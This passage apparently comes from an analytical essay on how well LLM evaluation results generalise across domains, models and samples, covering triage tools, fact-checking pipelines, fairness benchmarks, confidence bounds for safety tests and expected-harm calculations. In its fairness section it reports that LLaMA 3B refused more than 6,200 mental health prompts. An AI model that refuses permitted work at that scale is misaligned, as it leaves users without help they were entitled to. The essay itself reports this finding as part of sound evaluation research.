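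Tailoring the scores to each domain made sense because general-purpose measures did poorly. Embedding similarity in particular tended to be very high between the originals and documents with serious errors. On the harder cases, even the best general measure, a GPT 5.4 judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the tailored scores. Evaluators who compare domains therefore face a trade-off between a single score, which may miss the errors that matter in some domains, and tailored scores, which may not share a common scale.

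Each domain has only about six documents, and most of the damage came from occasional large failures. If one document out of six loses 30 points, the domain's average falls by five. A loss of just over 12 points on one document would push an otherwise perfect domain below the 98% standard. Small differences between domains are therefore not convincing, but the broad contrast between Python and most other domains is, because it holds for nearly every model.

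The strongest evidence about a cause comes from an experiment on document length. Laban and colleagues took one long document from each of five domains and cut it down to several sizes, keeping the same editing instructions. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Little else changed, so length very likely caused the difference. Researchers comparing domains whose texts differ in length could easily mistake this effect for one of subject matter.

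### Noise in reviews and tables

Text length may also explain a result in *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026). They tested GPT-5 mini as an automated judge, a model that labels data in place of a person, and gave it 20 worked examples for each task. They damaged the inputs by increasing amounts, with five runs at each level. For text, they dropped words, swapped letters and added typing errors. The table shows how far accuracy fell across the full scale of damage, estimated from a straight line fitted to the results.

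| Dataset | Number of labels | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, full film reviews | 2 | 21 points |
| Financial PhraseBank, sentences from financial news | 3 | 37 points |
| Yelp, reviews of businesses | 5 | 41 points |
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 2 | 42 points |

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that accuracy fell less on IMDB than on Yelp because random guessing is right half the time with IMDB's two labels but only a fifth of the time with Yelp's five. This would limit how far the IMDB score could fall. But SST-2 also has two labels, and its fitted line is the steepest of the four.

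IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews and have the same number of labels, but performance fell twice as much on SST-2. A likely reason is that a long IMDB review contains many clues to the writer's opinion, so some survive the damage, while a single SST-2 sentence may depend on one word. The measured fall for film reviews would therefore be twice as large in a study that used SST-2 as in one that used IMDB.

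The researchers also added random noise to the numbers in data tables on subjects such as flowers, credit and disease. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets. They treat the results on the other datasets as a warning, because a judge whose accuracy doesn't fall when its input is severely damaged may be relying on shortcuts or memorised data.

A score that stays flat under noise may reflect a low starting level. Noise had an estimated effect of zero on a dataset about predicting whether a person's eyes are open from brain recordings. A model that can't interpret the recordings performs no worse when they get noisier. On undamaged data, median accuracy was 61.8% for the datasets that noise didn't affect and 69.1% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +19 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

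Khomiakov and Frellsen describe a gap between text and tables, but there is no common unit for measuring the damage to each. Nobody can say how many typing errors in a review equal a given amount of noise in a blood test. Stronger noise might have caused more losses in the tables, or weaker noise fewer losses in the texts. The same problem arises whenever a study claims to make "the same change" in different domains.

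### Speakers in five fields

The ranking of domains can also depend on who or what does the measuring. Chen (2026), in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse*, used 256 YouTube interviews with 41 public figures from five fields to test how much a conclusion depends on how the transcripts are prepared and how the measurements are made. As a test case, Chen calculated the correlation across each speaker's interviews between how negative and how emphatic the speaker sounded.

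Chen prepared the transcripts in two ways, from YouTube's captions and with software that separates voices in the audio. The table shows how much the correlation changed, on average, when only the preparation changed. A language model rated the sentences in one analysis, and a program counted words from fixed lists in the other.

| Field | Speakers | Change with language model | Change with word lists |
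|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Academia | 9 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Central banking | 5 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Geopolitics | 8 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Media | 9 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The two columns rank the fields in almost opposite orders. Academia ties for least stable when measured with the language model but is the most stable when measured with the word lists. Chen points out that the lists came from work on financial and geopolitical speech and lack the phrases academics use to express doubt. The lists can't detect changes in phrases they don't include, so academia's stability on that measure may be partly an artefact.

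Sample size matters even more. The change under the language model averaged 0.13 for the four speakers with at least 16 interviews and 0.44 for the others, who had four or five each. Without those four (two investors, an economist and a geopolitical analyst), the averages would be about 0.55 for finance, 0.49 for academia and 0.45 for geopolitics, with central banking and media unchanged. The domains stay in the same order, so unequal samples did not create it. But every remaining figure comes from correlations over four or five interviews, which are so unstable that the order could still be due to chance.

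Chen thinks the patterns within each method can be used to predict where preparation will matter. The table gives little support for this, because a researcher would make nearly opposite predictions depending on the method. Chen's advice to test at least two methods before drawing a conclusion is much better supported.

### How to separate the causes

In a better study, researchers would start by writing an Evaluator prompt for each domain and testing every prompt in every domain. Suppose accuracy on claims falls by 4 points with the fact-checking prompt and by 12 with the triage prompt, while triage notes show the reverse. Triage would appear three times as fragile as fact-checking if researchers used only the fact-checking prompt, and fact-checking would appear three times as fragile as triage if they used only the triage prompt. If accuracy on claims fell more than accuracy on triage notes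 under every prompt, the fit of the prompt would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

Each domain would need several prompts of each kind, because the wording of a single prompt can produce an odd result. In the first version of Fernandez's series of 20 prompts, separation was lowest at the middle of the scale, and further tests showed that this was due to the wording of the prompt at that point.

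The samples should match in the number of labels, the number of items per label and, as far as possible, the length of the texts. Researchers could match the starting level by counting only the items that the pipeline labelled correctly before the change, but some of those correct labels would be lucky guesses. If a system either knows the answer or guesses at random, about 6% of its correct answers are lucky at 80% accuracy with five labels, and about 36% are lucky at 36% accuracy with six labels. Many of these lucky answers would become errors on a second run even if nothing had changed. Researchers could run the unchanged pipeline twice to count such errors, then subtract them from the loss.

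The experiment would not be especially large for an automated system. Testing 500 items in each of three domains, with three prompts and five repeats, both with and without the Evaluator, would take 45,000 runs. People would only need to label a sample of the items.

Human labelers could show whether rewriting the texts made the task itself harder. One group would label the original texts and another the rewritten ones, both without search tools. If people lose as much accuracy as the model, the rewriting probably removed information that any reader would need. If they lose much less, the model is using the text badly. If people can't reliably label even the original claims, the input was already inadequate before the rewriting.

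Even then, domains would differ in many ways at once. To test a particular cause, researchers should vary it within a domain, as Laban and colleagues did with length. Researchers could add the staffing figures to the claim about police officers, or remove the vital signs from a triage note, and then measure how much performance falls with the same Evaluator in each version. If adding evidence to claims brought the drop in performance on them close to the drop on triage notes, the missing evidence would explain much of the gap between the two domains.

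## What results in a few domains say about the next one

Suppose a housing agency wants to use Fernandez's pipeline to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Nobody has tested the pipeline on repair requests, so the agency has to predict its performance from the results on political claims, film reviews and triage notes. Each result comes from at least 50 texts, but the sample size for this prediction is three, the number of domains, and adding another 5,000 film reviews would not increase it.

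### A sample of three domains

In version 2 of Fernandez's paper, the separation between labels fell by 10.3% on political claims, 28.2% on film reviews and 9.1% on triage notes. The mean, *m*, is 15.9% and the standard deviation, *s*, is 10.7 percentage points. With *K* domains, the 95% intervals are

average over all domains: *m* ± *t* × *s*/√*K*

result in one new domain: *m* ± *t* × *s*√(1 + 1/*K*)

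The multiplier *t* is about 2 when there are many domains but 4.30 when there are only three, because three values give only a rough estimate of how much domains vary. The average compression over all domains could therefore be anywhere from about −11% to 42%, and the compression in a fourth domain anywhere from about −37% to 69%. A negative value means the labels move further apart. The agency can't tell from these ranges whether the pipeline would compress its labels severely, slightly or not at all.

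Testing more domains would narrow the interval for the average, but the interval for a new domain would stay wide because the domains would still differ from one another. If 20 domains had the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the average would run from 11% to 21%, and the interval for a new domain from −7% to 39%.

Statisticians who combine studies of the same question call the wider range a prediction interval. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) describes it as a range for the true effect in "a future comparable study". *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that one established method can give intervals that are much too narrow when there are few studies, and cites a warning that the underlying model may not work well with fewer than five.

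The calculation for Fernandez's domains assumes that compression follows a bell curve across domains, which can't be checked with three values. It also assumes that Fernandez drew the domains at random from a list of all the domains where someone might use the pipeline. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), a theoretical study, makes a similar assumption when it works out how many domains a learning program needs to see. No such list exists, and Fernandez chose public datasets with ordered labels. If these three domains resemble one another more than they resemble repair requests, the interval is too narrow. If the next domain were restaurant reviews, the result on film reviews would probably be a better guide than the interval. Part of the spread may also be noise from small samples, in which case true compression varies less between domains than the three figures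 do.

Fernandez could reply that the study was meant only to show that compression isn't confined to fact-checking. That weaker claim needs much less evidence, since one other domain with a clear loss is enough. But the paper's abstract calls compression a "generalizable phenomenon", which is a stronger claim. Even a loss in all three domains is weak evidence of how common the effect is. If it occurred in only 37% of domains, about one in 20 random samples of three domains would still show it in all three.

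### Six domains and one collapse

Studies that cover more domains show that the differences can be very large. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) tested multi-agent systems that an algorithm had tuned for one domain. The algorithm used up to 100 training questions to choose the agents' roles and which agents send messages to which. They then ran each system, unchanged, on questions from five other domains. One tuning method, AgentDropout, starts with a densely connected team and removes agents or links. The other, AFlow, builds a system up from a single simple prompt.

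So and colleagues report that the AgentDropout system tuned on legal questions fell from 63.5% accuracy on law to an average of 55.8% on the other five domains. Those two figures come from different tests, and some tests are harder than others. Systems tuned for each of those five domains averaged 56.3% on the same tests, so the system tuned on law lost only half a point by being used outside its field. The table gives the same comparison for every system, as an average difference in percentage points across the five tests, using the published accuracies for GPT-oss-20B.

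| Tuned on | AgentDropout | AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Law | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Detective puzzles | −16.0 | −1.4 |
| Questions across several documents | +1.0 | −5.2 |
| Science | −9.0 | −2.5 |
| Mathematics | −0.5 | −6.1 |
| Commonsense questions | −42.8 | −9.4 |

Three of the AgentDropout systems transferred with almost no loss, but the one tuned on commonsense questions scored only 0.6% on law, 0.5% on detective puzzles and 0.1% on science. Its training questions all had true-or-false answers, and an agent described by So and colleagues answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. The main obstacle was probably the answer format rather than the subject.

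A study of only three of the six systems could easily have missed the 43-point loss, because half of the 20 possible sets of three leave out the system that collapsed. A researcher with one of those sets might have reported moderate losses at worst.

Even the good results may not apply to a pipeline like Fernandez's. In some cases that So and colleagues found, the agents stopped following their roles but the final answer was still correct because one agent had solved the problem on its own. Those agents could see the question, whereas Fernandez's Decider can't fall back on the original text.

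### Bias across nine domains

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that treats people fairly in one domain also does so in others. They ran eight models on 12 datasets from nine domains, including medicine, law, recruitment and education. Most tests changed details such as a person's gender or ethnicity, or compared results between groups. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on each dataset, with 1 the fairest, and gave more weight in the overall score to domains where bias does more harm.

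The scores varied greatly. The small model LLaMA 3B scored 0.87 on education but 0.16 on film recommendations. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias "does not transfer predictably" between domains, so developers need to test each domain separately.

The advice is sound, but the scores may vary just as much within a domain. Medicine, mental health and chatbots each have two datasets, and in all three domains the correlation between models' fairness scores on the two is only about 0.1. It should be higher if a model's fairness depended mainly on the domain. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.10 on one mental health dataset and 0.65 on the other. With only eight models, the true value of each correlation could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.75. Still, there is no evidence in these scores that a model's fairness is easier to predict on a new dataset in a familiar domain than in a new domain.

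Some of the disagreement comes from how the results were scored. The score for one medical dataset compares accuracy between patient groups, while the score for the other measures how much misleading cues lower accuracy. On one of the mental health datasets, LLaMA 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the scoring method counted its empty answers as low fairness.

### The same service with different users

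Inputs can also change within a single domain. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained small models on messages from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on messages from another. They compared each model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on messages from the test's own period, group or region, and used GPT-4o to judge which gave the better response.

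| What changed | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. In Seegmiller and Preum's abstract, the phrase "large performance drops (73% average loss)" means that the models lost an average of 73% of comparisons, not that their performance fell by 73%. The figure doesn't measure how much worse their responses were, so a model could lose 88 comparisons out of 100 by small margins and still be useful.

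The size of the change in the messages doesn't explain the pattern either. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, messages from different user groups were more alike (0.61) than messages from different periods (0.54), but the loss rate was twice as high across user groups. The study design may explain part of this difference. The oracle for a later month also trained on messages from the earlier months, so it had much in common with the model it was compared with. The oracle for a user group trained only on that group, and some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. The researchers kept the test messages out of the training data, but near-copies may have remained. Training two models on separate random samples from the same group would show how often one loses to the other when nothing has changed.

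Seegmiller and Preum describe 192 settings, which amount to far fewer than 192 independent tests. Of these, 72 are pairings of the same nine regions and 56 are pairings of the same eight user groups, and all the messages came through one free service. The results are still a good reason to check a system again when its users change.

### No misses in ten patients

Cases within a domain need the same care. Fernandez's triage sample includes ten patients at ESI 1, the most urgent level. Suppose a pipeline rates all ten correctly. If it misses a share *p* of such patients, and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

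*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a pipeline is tested on ten patients in the most urgent category and misses none, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 26%. A pipeline that misses a quarter of such patients would pass this test about 6% of the time.

| Independent cases without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

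The last row comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which applies this kind of calculation to safety tests. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

ChatGPT Health gave no under-triaged answers in 128 responses about classic emergencies, but the prompts were versions of only four scenarios. The highest miss rate compatible with this result is 2.3% if each response counts as an independent case, and 53% if each scenario does.

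The right figure depends on how alike the responses to one scenario are. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this. It is 0 if two responses to the same scenario are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* responses per scenario, the effective number of independent cases is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

*ρ* can't be estimated from the 128 clean responses alone, because they were all correct. Adding the asthma and diabetes scenarios gives an estimate of about 0.75. At that value, the 128 responses provide about as much information as five independent patients, and the highest miss rate compatible with them is 43%. The estimate of *ρ* is rough, since it comes from six scenarios and depends heavily on the asthma case.

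*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect directly. In one experiment, a small model attempted sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to the next. When they came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

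Related items are not always this alike. In a test of programming tasks, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, a much smaller loss. Evaluators therefore have to measure the similarity, and the results of a test with very few sources aren't enough to do this. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals Qiu calculated by resampling projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Estimates of *ρ* from other systems' earlier results worked much better.

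### One failure and no failures

ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient is enough to prove that the product could under-triage someone close to respiratory failure. Correct advice about strokes doesn't change this, and even thousands of correct answers could not have ruled out the error. The proof applies only to that version of the product and to the format of the test, and it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

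To show that such errors are absent or rare, a test needs cases of every important kind. Another thousand correct responses about strokes and severe allergic reactions would push the calculated miss rate towards zero, but none would involve the kind of emergency that the product missed. The formula's limit on the miss rate applies only to the kinds of cases that the testers included. Kaur treats coverage as a separate requirement from sample size, which means that a test also needs inputs that represent real use and some evidence that success doesn't depend on the particular items tested.

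A clean result is also weak evidence if a dangerous system would probably have passed. Suppose a dangerous triage system misses 1% of classic emergencies and a safe one misses 0.5%. By Kaur's method, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.99/0.995, so four independent cases lower those odds by only 2%. If the dangerous system misses half of a harder set of cases and the safe one misses 5%, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95. Four of these harder cases then lower the odds by a factor of 13, a reduction that would take hundreds of the classic cases.

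Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure. In the main example, a tester uses 520 prompts to decide whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But both results favour the lower rate, because one failure is fewer than the five or so expected at 1% and the two to three expected at 0.5%. Kaur acknowledges that the direction of the evidence changes in this way. The example shows that zero failures are stronger evidence for the lower rate than one failure is, but it doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh evidence for the higher rate.

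### Three models from one family

Fernandez also generalises across models, concluding that the clustering of verdicts near the middle of the scale is not specific to a single model because it appeared with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. That is true, but one company developed all three, and they probably share much of their training data and methods. If that training made them favour cautious verdicts, the clustering would have the same cause in all three. The comparison also covered only the labels given to political claims, so it doesn't show that compression, or the results in the other two domains, would be the same with each model.

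*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about repeated answers from one model. They share the same parameters and training history, so treating them as answers from separate people makes the sample look larger than it is. More items can support a claim about GPT-4.1, but a claim about language models in general needs more models than most studies include, from several developers. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum for standard methods at about 50 independent groups. It warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

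Related models can also behave very differently. On the mental health dataset where GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 for fairness, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.57. So although results for models in the same family are not independent, testing one model is not a safe substitute for testing the others.

The same applies to a model's successor. Developers may change the training data, the training method or the default behaviour between versions, sometimes without changing the product's name. GPT-4.1 was 15 months old when Fernandez posted the paper. In the triage tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 did far better than ChatGPT Health on the same asthma prompts.

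Changing the model can also undo a success. So and colleagues tuned one system on a mixture of all six domains. With AgentDropout and GPT-oss-20B, it averaged 56.8% across the six tests, close to the 57.5% that specialised systems averaged in their own domains. With Qwen3-30B-A3B instead, the mixed system averaged 22.0%, against 49.3% for the specialised ones. So and colleagues describe the trends for the two models as similar, but the gap was far larger with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A developer who replaces the model in a pipeline should therefore rerun the old test and compare the answers item by item. This takes little work because the items and reference labels already exist.

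## From error rates to a claim about safety

Rerunning an old test after changing the model shows whether the error rates have changed, but not whether they are acceptable, because that depends on the harm the errors do.

### Expected harm

Let *πᵢ* be the share of cases whose true label is *i*, *P*(*j* | *i*) the probability that the pipeline gives such a case the label *j*, and *cᵢⱼ* the cost when it does. The expected harm per case is

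*H* = Σ *πᵢ* × *P*(*j* | *i*) × *cᵢⱼ*, summed over all true labels *i* and assigned labels *j*

Correct answers usually do no harm. If every error counts as one unit of harm, *H* is the error rate, so anyone who judges safety by accuracy is assuming that all errors do equal harm.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital and 50 of them are emergencies. The table compares two invented triage systems, counting each over-triaged patient as one unit of harm.

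| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Other patients over-triaged, out of 950 | 190 | 175 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Harm if a missed emergency costs 10 units | 240 | 375 |
| Harm if a missed emergency costs 50 units | 440 | 1,175 |

Both systems make 195 errors, but B misses 15 more emergencies than A, four times as many, and over-triages 15 fewer patients. A therefore does less harm if missing an emergency is worse than over-triaging a patient, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

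A third system, C, is harder to compare with A. It misses only two emergencies but over-triages 400 patients, so its accuracy is 59.8%. It misses three fewer emergencies than A but raises 210 more false alarms. C is the better choice only if a missed emergency is at least 70 times as bad as an unnecessary alarm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

The mix of patients matters as much as how bad each type of error is. Suppose the hospital offers A and B on a public website where only 5 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, and the error rates at each level stay the same. A would then miss 0.5 emergencies on average and raise 199 false alarms, while B would miss 2 and raise 183. In this setting, A is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about ten false alarms. Only about one in 45 of A's warnings would be for a real emergency, compared with one in five in the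 hospital, and users might learn to ignore them.

### A drift to the middle in two domains

In the second version of Fernandez's paper, the pipeline's most common triage answer was ESI 3, and its verdicts on political claims clustered around half-true. Both look like the same mild fault on a five-level scale, but their consequences are very different.

If a pipeline moves a patient from ESI 1 to ESI 3, someone who needs life-saving treatment immediately has to wait with people who seem stable. If it moves a patient from ESI 5 to ESI 3, someone who needs no tests takes up a place in the queue. Measures based only on the size of an error give both errors the same score.

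A pipeline that rates a false claim half-true gives the politician undeserved credit for accuracy, while one that rates a true claim half-true unfairly damages the politician's reputation. It isn't obvious which error is worse. A newsroom can correct either verdict later, although the correction may not reach everyone who saw the original.

A triage error mainly affects one patient, but the harm from a wrong fact-checking verdict depends on how many people read it and act on it. One error about a claim that a million people see before an election could do more damage than a hundred errors about claims that nobody reads. An estimate of harm for a fact-checking pipeline should therefore weight claims by their audience, which accuracy on a dataset such as LIAR doesn't do.

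### Setting the costs

Over-triage can harm patients, though it is often treated as the safe choice when the harm from each kind of error is uncertain. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, explains that unnecessary advice to seek urgent care adds to crowding in emergency departments, which earlier research links to delays and worse outcomes. A false alarm may therefore harm a different patient, who waits longer as a result. The harm per false alarm may also rise with the number of false alarms, since ten extra patients may hardly affect a quiet department but could overwhelm a full one. The formula above assumes that each error does a fixed amount of harm, so it would not account for this increase.

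The people affected by these errors also see them differently. A patient mostly fears a missed heart attack, a hospital manager has to staff the department, and someone without insurance may face a large bill for an unnecessary visit. No accuracy study can settle how to weigh these concerns against one another, but researchers can publish the full confusion matrix and the break-even ratio, such as the 70 in the comparison between A and C. Hospitals can then see whether their disagreement about how much harm each error does affects the choice.

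Mekky and colleagues use a simpler method in their study of fairness, weighting whole domains instead of individual errors. They give each dataset a weight of 3 if biased answers could do severe harm, 2 for moderate harm and 1 for mild harm. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count as severe; education, recommendations and translation as moderate; and news summaries and general chatbots as mild. They judge severity by whether the harm can be undone, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and how quickly the harm follows. They acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and encourage users to choose their own.

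They also report that the weights substantially change the ranking of models, but their published scores don't support this. They report that GPT-4.1 falls from 60.3 without weights, in second place, to 47.5 with them, but the plain average of its 12 scores is 48.6. In recalculated averages for all eight models, the weights change no model's score by more than about three points and reverse the order of only two pairs of models, whose scores were already close.

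The number of datasets in each domain also implicitly weights the score. Medicine has two severe datasets and law has one, so medicine counts twice as much as law. General chatbots, with two mild datasets, count as much as translation, with one moderate dataset. Because the final score is an average, a model can make up for poor results in mental health with good results in news summaries. That may be acceptable when comparing general-purpose models, but a crisis service doesn't benefit from a model's ability to summarize news fairly.

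### What an urgency level leaves out

Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* that an evaluation of a triage tool for patients should also cover the tool's questions, its explanations and the summary it writes for staff. Their framework, SAFE-Triage, combines human and language-model ratings, automatic measures and simulated cases. They applied it to two tools. In the "prompted" tool, GPT-5.2 does the whole triage. In the "rule-augmented" tool, a statistical model sets the ESI level from a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, and a language model mainly handles the wording.

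The table shows how the tools' ESI levels compared with those of nurses for 10,030 patients from the Boston hospital.

| | Prompted tool | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triaged, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triaged, all patients | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triaged, ESI 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Rated ESI 3 or less urgent, ESI 1 patients | 1.9% | 45.1% |

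The prompted tool under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall but 67.1% of the most critical patients (ESI 1). The overall rate can be so much lower because ESI 1 patients made up at most about a fifth of the sample (13.1/67.1).

The last row matters even more for harm. When the prompted tool got these patients wrong, it nearly always placed them at ESI 2, while the rule-augmented tool often placed them at ESI 3 or below. In an emergency department, moving a patient from level 1 to level 2 could delay resuscitation. A patient at home might be told to go to hospital now at either level, and the error would then do little harm. The same matrix can therefore imply different amounts of harm in two deployments, depending on what each service does with the label.

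Some of these errors may have occurred because neither tool had the patients' vital signs. But a tool that people use at home usually won't have them either, so their absence limits the service even if the model makes the best possible use of what it receives.

A more serious gap in the sample is that all the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, and only 43 of the 10,030 were at ESI 4 or 5. Heerschap and colleagues accept that their results therefore can't show whether the tools recognise people who could safely stay at home. Most users of a public service would probably be in that group, so an estimate of expected harm based on this sample would leave out the most common cases.

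The other measures often gave conflicting results about which tool was better. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 written cases 20 times each, the rule-augmented tool gave the same ESI level every time, while the prompted tool gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. The prompted tool was nevertheless more accurate. The rule-augmented tool scored better on a standard readability formula, but two clinicians rated the prompted tool clearer, at 5.98 out of 6 against 4.96. The clinicians knew which tool they were rating, which may have influenced their ratings.

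Clinicians and non-clinicians also disagreed. The correlation between their ratings of the same patient dialogues was 0.13 for the prompted tool and −0.12 for the rule-augmented one, so a hospital can't assume that an explanation its doctors like will also suit its patients. The non-clinicians were two postgraduate students, so the study doesn't show what older, sicker or less educated patients would think.

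Harm can also be much higher in one group than on average. For patients with acute neurological complaints, under-triage rose to 26.3% with the prompted tool and 58.3% with the rule-augmented tool. These complaints include strokes, for which delay can be especially damaging. A hospital should calculate expected harm separately for such groups and for those that nurses already tend to under-triage.

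### Asking and abstaining

The tests with the 40 written cases also show how an evaluation can treat missing information as evidence that a symptom is absent. A simulated patient answered the rule-augmented tool's questions and said "no" whenever the medical record didn't mention a symptom. Of the answers, 78% were negative, and Heerschap and colleagues can't tell how many of these were for symptoms the patient had really denied. A real patient might have said "I'm not sure", and a good nurse would then have asked again.

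The expected-harm formula can include such responses if the matrix has one extra column for asking for more information and another for passing the case to a person, each with its own harm values. Suppose system A passes 60 of its 1,000 patients to a nurse, including four of the five emergencies it would have missed and 56 patients it would have over-triaged. If a missed emergency counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as one, and the nurse assesses all 60 correctly, harm from errors falls from 440 to 184 units. The referrals are worthwhile as long as each assessment counts as less than about four false alarms.

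*CARE-Bench* includes cases in which the correct response is to ask for the information needed to choose a level of care, while also giving brief safety precautions. The precautions matter because questions take time, and a patient who can hardly breathe should not have to answer them before being told to call an ambulance.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on asking and abstaining, though for a different kind of triage. The models tested had to decide whether a hospital must report a safety incident under Minnesota's rules. In 3,455 of the 5,074 synthetic cases, the incident report contained every fact that mattered. In 1,362, a decisive fact was missing, and the model could ask an automated information service for it. In the remaining 257, the facts were complete but the rules were unclear, so the correct verdict was "uncertain". The table shows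 the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Complete | Missing fact | Unclear rules | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6 | 92.4 | 65.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8 | 67.9 | 6.2 | 79.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.3 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |

GPT-5 was right in 90.2% of all cases, but it recognised only 7.8% of the cases with unclear rules and called most of the ones it missed reportable. Such cases make up only 5% of the test, so these errors barely affect the overall score. A model that never answered "uncertain" could still score 94.9%.

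A correct verdict can also hide a model's failure to ask for missing information. Across the cases with a missing fact, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict 67.9% of the time but asked no questions 77.1% of the time. It must therefore have reached the right verdict without asking anything in at least 45% of these cases. Because Han and colleagues designed the cases so that the missing fact could have changed the verdict, the model was guessing or relying on what is usually true. In triage, the same habit would fail unusual patients, even though it would work well for typical ones.

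These results come from invented reports about legal duties, so they don't predict how often the models would abstain with patients. The information service also gave exact answers to well-chosen questions, but people often leave out the important symptom, misunderstand the question, or misread the advice.

### A model alone and a person with the model

Even careful readers can disagree about what a chatbot has advised. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), two people classified how soon each free-text recommendation told the user to seek an assessment, and their weighted agreement was 82.6%. The language model that classified the recommendations for the whole study gave almost identical answers when it repeated the task, but its weighted agreement with the two people was 81.6%. A patient in distress may interpret the same advice differently.

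Such misunderstandings can have large effects. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any other source, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

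The models did much better alone than participants did when using them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9%. Participants using a model chose the right action in at most 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%.

The conversations show where the information was lost.

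| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

This resembles the handovers in a multi-agent pipeline, except that a person writes the model's input and then makes the decision. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later. In two other conversations, participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

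Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better.

Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition and did not penalize wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list when working alone would have had an advantage. The courses of action are a fairer comparison because participants and models both had to choose one of five. The models' lead there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

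For a claim about safety, the comparison with the control group matters more than the comparison with the model alone. People who can't use a chatbot will still decide what to do, so the harm from the service is the difference between their decisions with it and without it. In the trial, access to a model made no clear difference to the course of action people chose. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. The control group did better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times those of participants who used models.

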